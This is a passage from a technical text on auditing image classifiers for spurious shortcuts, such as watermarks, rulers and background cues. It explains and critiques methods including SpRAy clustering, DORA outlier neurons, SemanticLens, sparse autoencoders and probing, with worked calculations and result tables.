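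To check the ranking, the researchers looked for artifacts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher $\tau$ was a strong sign of an artifact. In the other two sets it was hardly better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artifacts too. The researchers judged this themselves from the images and class descriptions, so the check is partly subjective. In a smaller experiment with coloured digits, one model relied noticeably on the colour even though $\tau$ was close to zero. Auditors can use $\tau$ to decide which classes to inspect first, but should not clear a class because its score is low.

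A high score can also come from a harmless cluster. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to $\tau$ contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed bare male upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not be used to identify them. An auditor who inspected only the most separate cluster would have missed this one.

Computing attributions for every image takes a lot of computation, and Anders and colleagues also tested a simpler search for outliers in a network's activations. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and trained a network on the result. An outlier score computed from the activations identified the patched photographs with an AUROC only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level. When they instead patched a tenth of all the photographs and relabelled those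 as airplanes, the AUROC was 1.0. The second case is easier because a patched dog differs from the real airplanes in more than the patch. The first result is weak evidence against searching activations in general, since the network may have ignored the patch, which would also give an AUROC near 0.5.

### Choices that affect the clusters

The original version of SpRAy clusters pixel heatmaps, which show which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not which features of those parts mattered. If a model classifies tissue by both texture and tint, the two cues occupy the same pixels, so the heatmaps may look alike whichever cue mattered more. Attributions to the channels of a deeper layer can still differ, because different channels may respond to texture and tint. A person can't view these attributions as an ordinary heatmap, but the software can still cluster them.

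According to Delzer and Bender, the choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting. For their images of squares, where background brightness was the shortcut, the sixth layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the twelfth, the second to last. For watermark opacity, tissue tint and follicle size, the last few layers usually worked best. Anders and colleagues found the highest separability for "laptop" and "mountain bike" in the pixel maps, but for "swimming trunks" at an intermediate layer. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't know the right layer either, and so should test several layers.

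A few eigenvectors may be enough to isolate one dominant cue, such as a watermark, but a cue made up of several features, such as gender in a photograph of a face, may need more.

Auditors usually plot the result in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which both try to keep similar images close together. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP separated groups more sharply but often broke a large group into pieces, which could suggest strategies that do not exist. The t-SNE plots were smoother and had less obvious boundaries, often arranging images gradually from one value of the shortcut to the other. Neither method was always better, so Delzer and Bender recommend comparing several plots. Their best results came with a t-SNE perplexity (roughly the number of neighbours it considers) between 10 and 70, and with UMAP's number of neighbours between 5 and 60.

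The clarity of the heatmaps was a poor predictor of which settings would produce useful clusters. Easily interpreted maps of the face photographs did not necessarily do so, while rather poor-looking maps of the squares often did. Clustering requires maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups, even if each one is hard for a person to read.

### How well the clusters matched known shortcuts

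Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply the group labels that many repair methods require. They knew which shortcut each of their datasets contained, so they could compare the clusters with the true groups. The table below gives results for the small groups, where class and shortcut disagree. The counts of correct images are calculated from the percentages Delzer and Bender report.

| Shortcut | Small group | True size | Images SpRAy put there | Of these, correct |
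|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Background brightness | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Watermark opacity | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Watermark opacity | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Hospital tint | Cancer, rarer tint | 10 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Hospital tint | Healthy, rarer tint | 10 | No usable labels | – |
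| Follicle size | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 (76%) |
| Follicle size | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 (63%) |
| Gender | Both small groups | 10 each | No usable labels | – |

All rows except those for follicles come from the symmetric datasets, in which the class and the shortcut match 98 percent of the time. For the watermark, the paper's text and tables differ on which version produced usable labels, and the figures here come from the tables.

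The small groups are the better test of SpRAy in the brightness and watermark data. Labels for the large groups were at least 99 percent correct, but putting every image in the large group would already be 98 percent correct. On the small groups, SpRAy was close to perfect for brightness, a simple cue that fills most of the image. It was much worse for the watermark, although the tag on the PASCAL VOC horses was also a kind of watermark. One likely reason is that the horse tag was either present or absent, while Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every face and varied only its opacity. The horse tag also appeared in about a fifth of its class, while only 2 percent of the faces that were not smiling had the bold watermark.

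The 20 percent figure looks slightly less bad when the goal is to search for unusual strategies. The cluster of 30 images contained six of the ten faces with a bold watermark, so these faces were ten times as common there as in the whole class. But the other 24 images did not belong, and someone who had never thought of watermark opacity would have to notice what the six had in common. An error rate of 80 percent is too high for repairing the model with group labels.

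These results may also be better than an ordinary audit would achieve. Delzer and Bender adjusted the settings extensively, and they knew what a good plot should show. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same clusters. But their datasets were unusually hard, with only 1,000 images in most cases and ten in each of the smallest groups. An auditor with more images of the rare groups might do better.

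#### Why automatic clustering mostly failed

People made the labels in the table by drawing boundaries around clusters on the plots by hand. Delzer and Bender also tried four automatic methods, which almost never gave usable labels. They suspect that these methods failed because the groups were very unequal in size. A simple calculation shows how this can happen with k-means, one of the four.

K-means groups points to minimise the sum of squared distances between each point and the centre of its cluster. Suppose 490 images are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, ten images with an unusual strategy sit together at 15, and k-means must form two clusters. Putting the ten in their own cluster, as a person would, gives a total of about 4,080, because the other 490 form one wide cluster. Splitting the 490 at 5 and adding the ten to the upper half gives about 1,560. The k-means criterion therefore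 favours splitting the ordinary images and hiding the unusual ones among them, even when the unusual ones are obvious on a plot.

DBSCAN was the only automatic method that occasionally worked. It groups points that lie densely together and does not require a fixed number of clusters. An auditor can use it for a first pass, but should still look at the plots.

#### When another artifact dominates

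In the tissue images, a few slides from hospital A had a black bar across part of the picture. All of them happened to be healthy, so the bar predicted the label perfectly whenever it appeared. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar rather than the tint. Delzer and Bender could not obtain labels for the healthy class. In the hair-colour data, the clusters often reflected the background colour instead of the person's gender.

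The black bar is a nuisance to a researcher who wants labels for tint, but it is a finding for an auditor who isn't looking for a particular feature, since the model may be relying on it. After finding the bar, the auditor may consider the search a success and never notice the tint. To reduce this risk, the auditor can set aside the images with the bar and run the search again, repeating this until the remaining clusters look harmless.

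### Starting from the model's errors

SpRAy does not use information about which predictions were wrong. This is an advantage when the shortcut works on nearly every available image, as the source tag did for the horses. If the audit set contains enough errors, they can also help reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on one tends to fail on the same kinds of image.

#### Slice discovery

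Slice discovery methods find groups of similar images, called slices, on which a model performs unusually badly. Typically, the software represents each labelled image by a network's activations, clusters images that are alike in both content and error, and ranks the clusters by error rate. A person then looks at the worst slices and tries to describe what their images share. If one slice consists of waterbirds in a forest, the background is a likely cause of the errors.

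Suppose an audit set has 2,000 images, and in 40 of them the shortcut points to the wrong class. A model that fails on 30 of those 40 and on 3 percent of the rest makes about 89 errors, a third of them due to the shortcut. That is probably enough for a visible slice. But in Delzer and Bender's tissue data, the 200 validation images produced only two errors, too few to form a pattern. And if an audit set contained no exceptions to the shortcut, there would be no such errors to find, but attribution maps could still highlight the cue.

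A slice may have many errors because its images are blurred, mislabelled or unusually difficult, rather than because the model used a shortcut. Slice discovery also does not show which feature the model used, so the auditor has to guess from the images. If a slice contains tissue samples from one hospital, for example, the feature could be related to the tint, the scanner or the patients.

#### The gradient trail

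Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), look at what would have to change inside the network to correct each error. If the model misses a waterbird photographed on land, the quickest correction may be to add signs of water to the activations, since the bird already has a waterbird's beak and feathers. If the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the quickest correction may be to remove signs of water.

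The method first needs a vocabulary of visual patterns. For each class, the software cuts the images predicted as that class into patches and records their activations at a late layer. It then approximates the matrix of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a recurring pattern of activations, and $U$ records how strongly each patch shows it. Since no entry is negative, a patch is a sum of concepts and one concept can't cancel another. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for photographs, with patches of about 50 pixels.

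Next, for each misclassified image with activations $a$ and true class $y$, the software takes one step that reduces the error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(h(a), y)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer and $d$ is the size of the step. The step changes only this image's activations, while the model's weights stay fixed. After setting any negative activations to zero, the software checks which concepts are active before and after. The bias score of a concept is the average of two numbers, the net share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, and the net share of false detections in which the step switches it off:

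$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

Suppose a model misses 20 waterbirds, and a "sea" concept is active in two of them before the step and 16 after. Then $E_{\text{FN}}$ = 14/20 = 0.70. If the concept is active in nine of ten false detections before the step and three after, $E_{\text{FP}}$ = 6/10 = 0.60, and the score is 0.65. A "feathers" concept that is active in 15 of the missed birds before the step and 17 after, and in four of the false detections before and three after, scores only 0.10.

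Vitry and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where background and class agreed in 95 percent of the training images. For concepts that scored above 0.55, background covered more than 80 percent of their most typical patches on average. An automatic labelling tool described the patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background label, compared with 0.15 for the others.

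On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, the corresponding correlations were only 0.16 and 0.12. The flagged patches seemed to show the length and shape of the hair, which are related to gender but easier to fit into a patch. The researchers think no single patch-sized pattern can capture gender, which depends on the whole face.

The researchers then removed the flagged concepts from the activations to see whether the models had been using them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9 to 63.8 percent, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7 percent. On the face images, it rose from 43.4 to 53.8 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for random concepts, but the random results varied so widely that this comparison is less convincing. The improvement suggests that a flagged concept can matter to the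 model's decisions even when it doesn't match the shortcut the researchers had in mind.

The method can also raise false alarms. It assumes that missed images still show the valid features of their class. If the model misses waterbirds because reeds hide their feet, the corrective step may add feet, and this valid feature would get a high score. The researchers derived the threshold of 0.55 from the same datasets they used to evaluate it. They report that no concept scored above 0.7 for models trained on digits without a colour shortcut, but some concepts may have scored between 0.55 and 0.7, which would be false alarms. An auditor should therefore look at the patches before treating a score as evidence.

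Like slice discovery, the gradient trail needs enough errors to work. When a model makes few, Vitry and colleagues suggest using targeted stress tests or images from a different distribution. For the tissue classifier, auditors could collect healthy and cancerous slides from a third hospital. Errors on those slides might reveal a reliance on tint, which two errors in 200 are too few to show.

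## Searching the network for outlier neurons

Clustering attribution maps and studying errors can reveal a cue only if some of the auditor's images show it. But a network that learned to detect watermarks during training may still contain a neuron for them, even if none of the auditor's images has a watermark. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) proposed *DORA* (data-agnostic representation analysis), which looks for such neurons using only the network's weights. It assumes that most neurons in a layer respond to features the task needs, such as fur or wheels, so a neuron for an artifact will behave unlike the rest.

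### Comparing neurons by what activates them

DORA starts by generating images that strongly activate each neuron, a technique called activation maximisation. The software begins with random noise $x$ and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the activation $f_i$ of neuron $i$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. The simplest form of this method tends to produce images that activate the neuron but look like noise to a person. Bykov and colleagues therefore used a version that builds the image from frequencies instead of pixels, and randomly shifts, rotates or rescales it before each step. The result can be a recognisable texture or shape, although it may not faithfully show what the neuron detects.

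An auditor with suitable data can use real images instead. The software splits the dataset into blocks and takes from each block the image that activates the neuron most. Real images are easier to understand, but they can only show features that the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Star Wars in CLIP, a network trained on an undisclosed dataset to match images with text. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet images that activate this neuron most are misleading, while the generated images show clearly what it detects.

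The software then shows each neuron's images to the network and records how the whole layer responds. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ on the images made for neuron $i$. In a layer of $k$ neurons, neuron $i$ gets the response vector $r_i = (\mu_1^i, \dots, \mu_k^i)$. The Extreme-Activation distance between two neurons depends on the angle between their vectors:

$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}{2}}, \qquad \cos(r_i, r_j) = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert\,\lVert r_j \rVert}$$

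The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.71 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On the first neuron's images, their average activations are 5 and 1, and on the second neuron's images they are 1 and 5. The vectors are (5, 1) and (1, 5), the cosine is 10/26 = 0.38, and the distance is 0.55. If the vectors were (5, 4) and (4, 5), the cosine would be 40/41 = 0.98 and the distance 0.11. Each neuron would then respond almost as strongly to the other's images as to its own, so they would probably detect similar things.

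This layer-wise distance uses the responses of every neuron in the layer, while a pairwise version uses only those of the two neurons being compared. With real images, the software can first put all neurons on a common scale, but without data it has to use the raw activations. A neuron that responds strongly to everything can then hide differences between the others. For example, adding a third neuron with an activation of 20 on all images turns the first pair of vectors into (5, 1, 20) and (1, 5, 20) and reduces the distance from 0.55 to 0.14.

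Unexpectedly small distances are also worth checking. In ResNet18, a common network trained on ImageNet, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close together although the objects look nothing alike. The photographs that activated both outputs had watermarks.

### Flagging and inspecting the outliers

Once the software has all the distances, it needs a rule for deciding which neurons stand out. Bykov and colleagues used the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how isolated a neuron is with how isolated its neighbours are. For neuron $A$ with its set $N(A)$ of $k$ nearest neighbours (a different $k$ from the layer size above), the local density is

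$$\rho(A) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N(A)} \max\{d(A,B),\, d_k(B)\}\right)^{-1}$$

where $d_k(B)$ is the distance from $B$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Taking the larger of the two distances keeps the density from becoming extreme when neurons are almost identical. The LOF is the neighbours' average density divided by the neuron's own:

$$\text{LOF}(A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \in N(A)} \frac{\rho(B)}{\rho(A)}$$

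If the average distance inside the brackets is 0.4 for a neuron and 0.1 for each of its neighbours, the densities are 2.5 and 10, and the LOF is 4. An ordinary neuron has an LOF of about 1. Because the comparison is local, a neuron with an average distance of 0.4 also has an LOF of about 1 if its neighbours have the same average distance.

The contamination setting determines what fraction of neurons the software flags. At 1 percent, the software flags five or six neurons in a layer of 512, whether the network has many faulty neurons or none. The auditor can therefore use the list to decide where to look first, but can't use its length to judge how faulty the network is.

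For each flagged neuron, the auditor looks at the generated images, real images that activate the neuron, and its nearest neighbours. If these suggest a cue, the auditor can add that cue to ordinary photographs and check whether the neuron's activation changes. The experts then compare the cue with the specification.

### A test with hidden digits

Bykov and colleagues tested whether such distances can identify neurons that do not belong. They trained one ResNet18 on two unrelated datasets, the 200 classes of small photographs in Tiny ImageNet and ten classes of handwritten digits. They then tried to pick out the ten digit outputs among the 210, using only the distances between outputs. They ran five outlier detectors 100 times each and measured the AUROC. For comparison, they also tested the Pearson distance, which is based on how closely two neurons' activations correlate across the same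 images.

| Outlier detector | Pearson distance | Pairwise distance, real images | Layer-wise distance, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The pairwise distance with real images had the best average, 0.90 compared with 0.80 for Pearson. But for real networks, Bykov and colleagues went on to use the layer-wise distance with generated images, which averaged 0.76. With LOF, the detector they chose, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.53 for Pearson with the same detector. The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of distance, and an auditor who doesn't know the fault can't tell which combination will work.

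The test was also fairly easy, because white digits on black look very different from photographs. Even with a good AUROC, a short list can miss most of the faulty neurons. At a contamination setting of 1 percent, the software would flag two or three of the 210 outputs, so even a perfect ranking would leave at least seven of the ten digits off the list.

### Watermark detectors in widely used networks

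Bykov and colleagues then searched late layers of three networks trained on ImageNet, and one version of CLIP.

| Network | Neurons in layer | Contamination setting | Neurons flagged | Suspicious neurons reported among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | 1 (Chinese characters) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 4 (Chinese characters) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 1 (Chinese characters) |
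| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | 2 (Chinese characters, Latin text) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | 1 (white backgrounds) |

The paper reports five outliers for ResNet18 but lists six. The images generated for one of them, neuron 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test this neuron, the researchers copied 998 ImageNet photographs and added a random string of seven common Chinese characters to each copy. Neuron 154 separated the marked copies from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94. Since the strings were random, the neuron was probably responding to Chinese characters in general rather than to particular words.

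Neuron 154's nearest neighbours were also sensitive to the Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues describe a cluster of seven such neurons. LOF had flagged only neuron 154, so an auditor who inspected only flagged neurons would have missed the other six. When the researchers fed the cluster's generated images back into the network, it mostly predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". Anders and colleagues had already found Chinese watermarks in the carton photographs, but the other four classes were new places to look for them.

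In DenseNet121, the neuron for Latin text was not among the ten outliers at the 1 percent cut-off. It appeared only when the researchers widened the cut-off to 3.5 percent, which meant 35 neurons to inspect. Its AUROC was 0.84 on photographs with added Latin text, and it kept most of this sensitivity when they fine-tuned the network on chest X-rays. An auditor who had found the Chinese-character neuron at 1 percent would have had no particular reason to widen the cut-off.

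The strongest outlier neuron in CLIP responded to white images and backgrounds. The other five flagged neurons seemed to encode rare but natural concepts, and Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that any of them was undesirable. They learned more from a two-dimensional map of the layer. When they inspected its clusters by hand, they found five neurons that responded to pornographic content, none of which LOF had flagged.

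Pahde and colleagues later applied DORA to a ResNet50 trained to recognise melanoma. The outliers included neurons for rulers and for white hair, both of which would count as suspect under the specification for skin-lesion models. This is useful evidence from another research group and another kind of image. However, rulers were already a known artifact of the image collection, so the researchers had a good idea what to look for.

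### Why a faulty neuron may not stand out

DORA assumes that faulty neurons are rare, and Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when they are not. For ResNet18, for example, they used LOF to compare each neuron with its 20 nearest neighbours. The watermark cluster had only seven neurons, so each one's nearest neighbours included neurons outside the cluster. In a tight cluster of 30, every neuron would have 20 close neighbours with the same fault, so all 30 would have an LOF of about 1 and look ordinary.

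In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 popular ImageNet networks for sensitivity to watermarks, using photographs with and without added characters. Nearly all the networks had class outputs that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters, including 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000. The researchers counted outputs with an AUROC close to 0 as sensitive, as well as those close to 1, because some outputs fell when the characters appeared. The classes most sensitive to Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable cue, but the classes most sensitive to Chinese characters had no such connection with text.

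A search of the neurons can also miss a strong shortcut. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some images of diseased patients in an endoscopy dataset and found that such dominant cues might not appear clearly as outliers among the neurons. Artificially brightened chest X-rays were hard to spot on the map of neurons but easy to find with SpRAy. Searching both the images and the neurons is therefore worthwhile, even when the auditor has enough data for either.

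Another problem is polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. DORA averages the responses to all of a neuron's generated images. If a neuron detects both fur and watermarks, and four of its five images happen to show fur, its average response will look much like that of an ordinary fur neuron.

Finally, an outlier may have little effect on the model's decisions. DORA measures what activates a neuron, not how that activation affects later layers. If a watermark raises a neuron's activation by 4, the score for "carton" rises by 2 when the neuron's weight for that class is 0.5, but by only 0.04 when the weight is 0.01. Pahde and colleagues also note that an outlier can be a valid but rarely needed strategy.

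### Searching neurons by description

SemanticLens lets users search a network's neurons with words (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*). It uses a second network such as CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors that are similar when an image and a text match. For each neuron $k$ in the audited model, SemanticLens collects the images that activate the neuron most, crops each one to the part that mattered for the activation, and averages the CLIP vectors of the crops into one vector, $\vartheta_k$. About 30 images per neuron were enough for ImageNet.

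To search for watermarks, the auditor enters the word "watermark", and the software ranks the neurons by how much closer their vectors are to that word than to an empty text. For a whole audit, the experts supply a list of valid features and a list of spurious ones. Each neuron then gets two scores. The spurious score is

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{s}\big\{\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)\big\}$$

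where $s$ runs over the spurious features and $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the vector of the empty text. The valid score works the same way. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "palm tree", 0.18 to "curved horns" and 0.22 to the empty text. If these are the best matches on the two lists, its spurious score is 0.09 and its valid score is −0.04. The software separately estimates how much each neuron contributed to the predictions for a class, so the auditor can ignore neurons that the model hardly uses for it.

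The lists can come from the "must use" and "must not use" rows of the specification. The search can also reveal missing features. In an ImageNet network, for example, no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. Neurons that match neither list are worth inspecting because they may respond to cues nobody thought of. But unlike DORA, SemanticLens needs images that contain the cue.

#### What the audits found

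Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons that were relevant to the class "ox" but matched none of their labels. Some responded to palm trees, Indian people or watermarks, all of which appear in the ox photographs. The palm-tree neuron was also relevant to "thatch" and "swimming trunks", and the watermark neuron to "safe" and "bulletproof vest".

They tested how much this mattered by generating pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, without an ox. The model's ox score separated real ox photographs from pictures containing just one of these features with an AUROC above 0.98. When the pictures contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for more than half of them. Each cue had little effect alone, so an audit that tested only one at a time would have underestimated the problem.

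The researchers then checked 26 more ImageNet classes and found spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These classes may not all have a serious fault. The researchers used each neuron's highest relevance on any test image, so a single photograph could make a neuron look important.

They also audited a melanoma classifier, using a version of CLIP trained on skin images. Neurons for red skin and blue band-aids contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" class, while ruler neurons contributed slightly more to "melanoma". They then switched off 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, which they had labelled as spurious, to test whether these were the neurons responsible. The model remained highly sensitive to the artifacts, and adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20 percent. The other neurons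 evidently carried enough information about redness to affect the predictions, although their labels did not show it. An auditor should therefore not treat a list of suspicious neurons as complete, even when every label on it is correct.

The labels also depend on how readable the neurons are. Dreyer and colleagues measured readability by the average similarity between the images that activate a neuron, and their scores had a correlation above 0.74 with people's judgements in user studies. By this measure, the neurons of vision transformers were less clear than those of ResNets. This is a problem for auditors because many recent models are transformers.

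### Splitting activations into clearer components

A sparse autoencoder addresses polysemanticity by replacing neurons with a larger set of components that are, ideally, easier to interpret. It is a small additional network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few components from a large collection:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \varepsilon(\mathbf{x})$$

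Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction in the activations, $a_i$ is the strength of that component in the current image, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. Training keeps $\varepsilon$ small while allowing only a few of the $a_i$ to be nonzero.

In a simple example, one neuron responds to fur and watermarks, and another to wheels and watermarks. The directions are (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.7, 0.7) for watermarks. Activations of (2.1, 2.1) could mean fur and wheels at a strength of 2.1 each, or a watermark at a strength of 3. The autoencoder represents them as a watermark because that takes only one component. This is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong for a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle.

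Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on several versions of CLIP, allowing 64 to be active per image. In one version, 17,455 components were active often enough to study. Most were hard to interpret, but those with stronger activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. This helps auditors because these components are also more likely to affect the output.

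To estimate how much component $j$ contributed to an output $y$, the researchers multiplied its activation by the output's sensitivity to it:

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They then looked for components that contributed much more than expected. With $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ as the mean and standard deviation of the contribution on reference images of the class, the software flags a component if

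$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

If a component contributes 0.02 to "crane" on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and contributes 0.06 on a new image, then $z$ is 4 and the auditor should look at that component. This method looks for unusual contributions to a single prediction, whereas DORA looks for neurons that are unusual within their layer. This method can therefore flag a common component if the model relies on it in the wrong place.

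The threshold of 3 can produce many false alarms. If the contributions were normally distributed, about 0.135 percent would exceed it by chance, which is about 86 flags across 1,000 ordinary images with 64 active components each. The actual number could be quite different, because a component that is inactive on most images won't have normally distributed contributions. More reference images would improve the estimates of $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ but would not make the distribution normal.

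Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues applied the rule to images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong ImageNet class. They inspected the flagged components by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Some were due to ambiguous words, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine, or to compound names such as "Egyptian cat". Others involved writing in the image or spurious visual features. The total therefore includes faults other than shortcuts, since confusing two meanings of a word is different from relying on a watermark.

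Their skin-lesion audit found a clearer case of Clever Hans behaviour. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a CLIP model for skin images, and two of its most influential components encoded a red or pink background. These accounted for only 4.9 and 2.8 percent of the model's output on average. But when they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. The classifier used redness as evidence against melanoma. Components that contribute little on average can evidently still have a large effect on images where the cue is strong.

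Adding redness had the opposite effect on the classifier in the SemanticLens audit, lowering its accuracy on images without melanoma. Both teams used skin images from the same public collection, ISIC 2019. An auditor therefore can't assume that an artifact found in one model will affect another in the same direction.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on other kinds of vision model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and vision-language models. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a component in an object detector that responded strongly to regions containing hands, and classifies it as spurious. This classification seems plausible because people often hold the objects that the detector has to find. But the images that activate the component cannot confirm it, because a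 detector might also represent hands to distinguish them from the objects they hold.

### Following the connections between components

A sparse autoencoder describes one layer at a time. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to find out which components affect which others. It also turns activations into a small number of active components, but its training goal is to predict what the network computes in the same layer and later ones. Its weights therefore show how strongly a component $s$ in one layer could drive a component $t$ in a later one:

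$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The first term adds up what $s$ writes to the layers between the two components, and the second is the pattern that activates $t$. Some pairs have a large weight but are almost never active together, so Chen and colleagues multiplied each weight by the share of cases in which both are active. A pair with a weight of 2 gets 0.02 if both components are active in 1 percent of cases, and 0.6 if both are active in 30 percent.

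They checked the connections by neutralising the ten components with the strongest links to a class and measuring accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. In a standard vision transformer, accuracy fell from 70 to 44 percent, compared with 66 percent after neutralising random components. In CLIP, it fell from 60 to 22 percent. When they chose components using the unadjusted weights instead, accuracy fell only to 60 percent in the vision transformer and 48 percent in CLIP. This is good evidence that the adjusted connections reflect what the models use, but it doesn't show whether that use is valid.

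To find shortcuts, the software first identifies the component that contributes most to a class, such as "freight car". It then looks for earlier components that are strongly connected to that one but rarely active on the images of the class that the researchers collected from three datasets. The search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which match earlier findings by other researchers. Chen and colleagues show results for only these two classes, so it is unclear how often the search would miss a shortcut or flag a valid feature.

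In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, they compared which components were active for water and land backgrounds and neutralised the ones that differed. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48 to 71 percent. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 53 percent, and removing random components lowered accuracy to 22 percent. This suggests that the transcoder isolated the background better. However, the components were selected using images sorted by background, so an auditor would already have to suspect that the background mattered. The researchers report accuracy only for the two groups with land backgrounds. Without a figure for landbirds on water, it is hard to tell whether the model became less dependent on the background or more inclined to predict "waterbird".

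The search for shortcuts can also miss cues that appear in most of the available images of a class. It classifies a strongly connected component as spurious if it is rare among those images, and as a valid cause if it is common. That works for graffiti, which most freight cars lack, but the water behind most waterbirds would be classified as a valid cause, just as the birds' feathers are.

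## Probing for a suspected cue

Probing starts from a cue the auditor already suspects, such as the water behind waterbirds, and tests how well the model's activations alone predict whether that cue is present. The suspicion can come from the specification, the history of the data or an outlier-based search.

### Building a probing dataset

The cleanest probing dataset consists of pairs of images that are identical except for the cue. To probe a skin-lesion model for rulers, the auditor collects photographs without a ruler, copies each one and pastes a ruler into the copy. The lesion, lighting and camera are the same in both images, so any consistent difference in activations comes from the edit. Bykov and colleagues built such pairs with Chinese characters to test neuron 154 in ResNet18.

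A pasted ruler can differ from a real one. Its edges may be unusually sharp, and a probe could learn those instead. To check for this, the auditor can make a third copy with a patch of ordinary skin pasted in the same way and see whether the probe responds to that too. The auditor should also vary the type, position and angle of the ruler, and keep some real photographs with rulers for the final test.

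Some cues can't be pasted into an image. For example, an auditor can't edit a chest X-ray by hand to change only the patient's sex, so they have to compare different patients matched for diagnosis, age, hospital and device. This gives weaker evidence than comparing two versions of the same image, because matching removes only the differences the auditor thought of. With either method, all images of one patient should be used either to fit the probe or to test it, not both.

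### Scoring single neurons

The simplest probe is a single neuron. If $a_i^+$ are its activations on the $n_+$ images with the cue and $a_j^-$ those on the $n_-$ images without it, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a_i^+ > a_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[a_i^+ = a_j^-]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has activations of 4, 1 and 0 on three photographs, and 5, 3 and 2 on the same photographs with a ruler. The image with the ruler wins seven of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.78. But the activation rose in all three pairs. AUROC mixes the effect of the cue with ordinary variation between photographs, so with paired data it is worth reporting both numbers.

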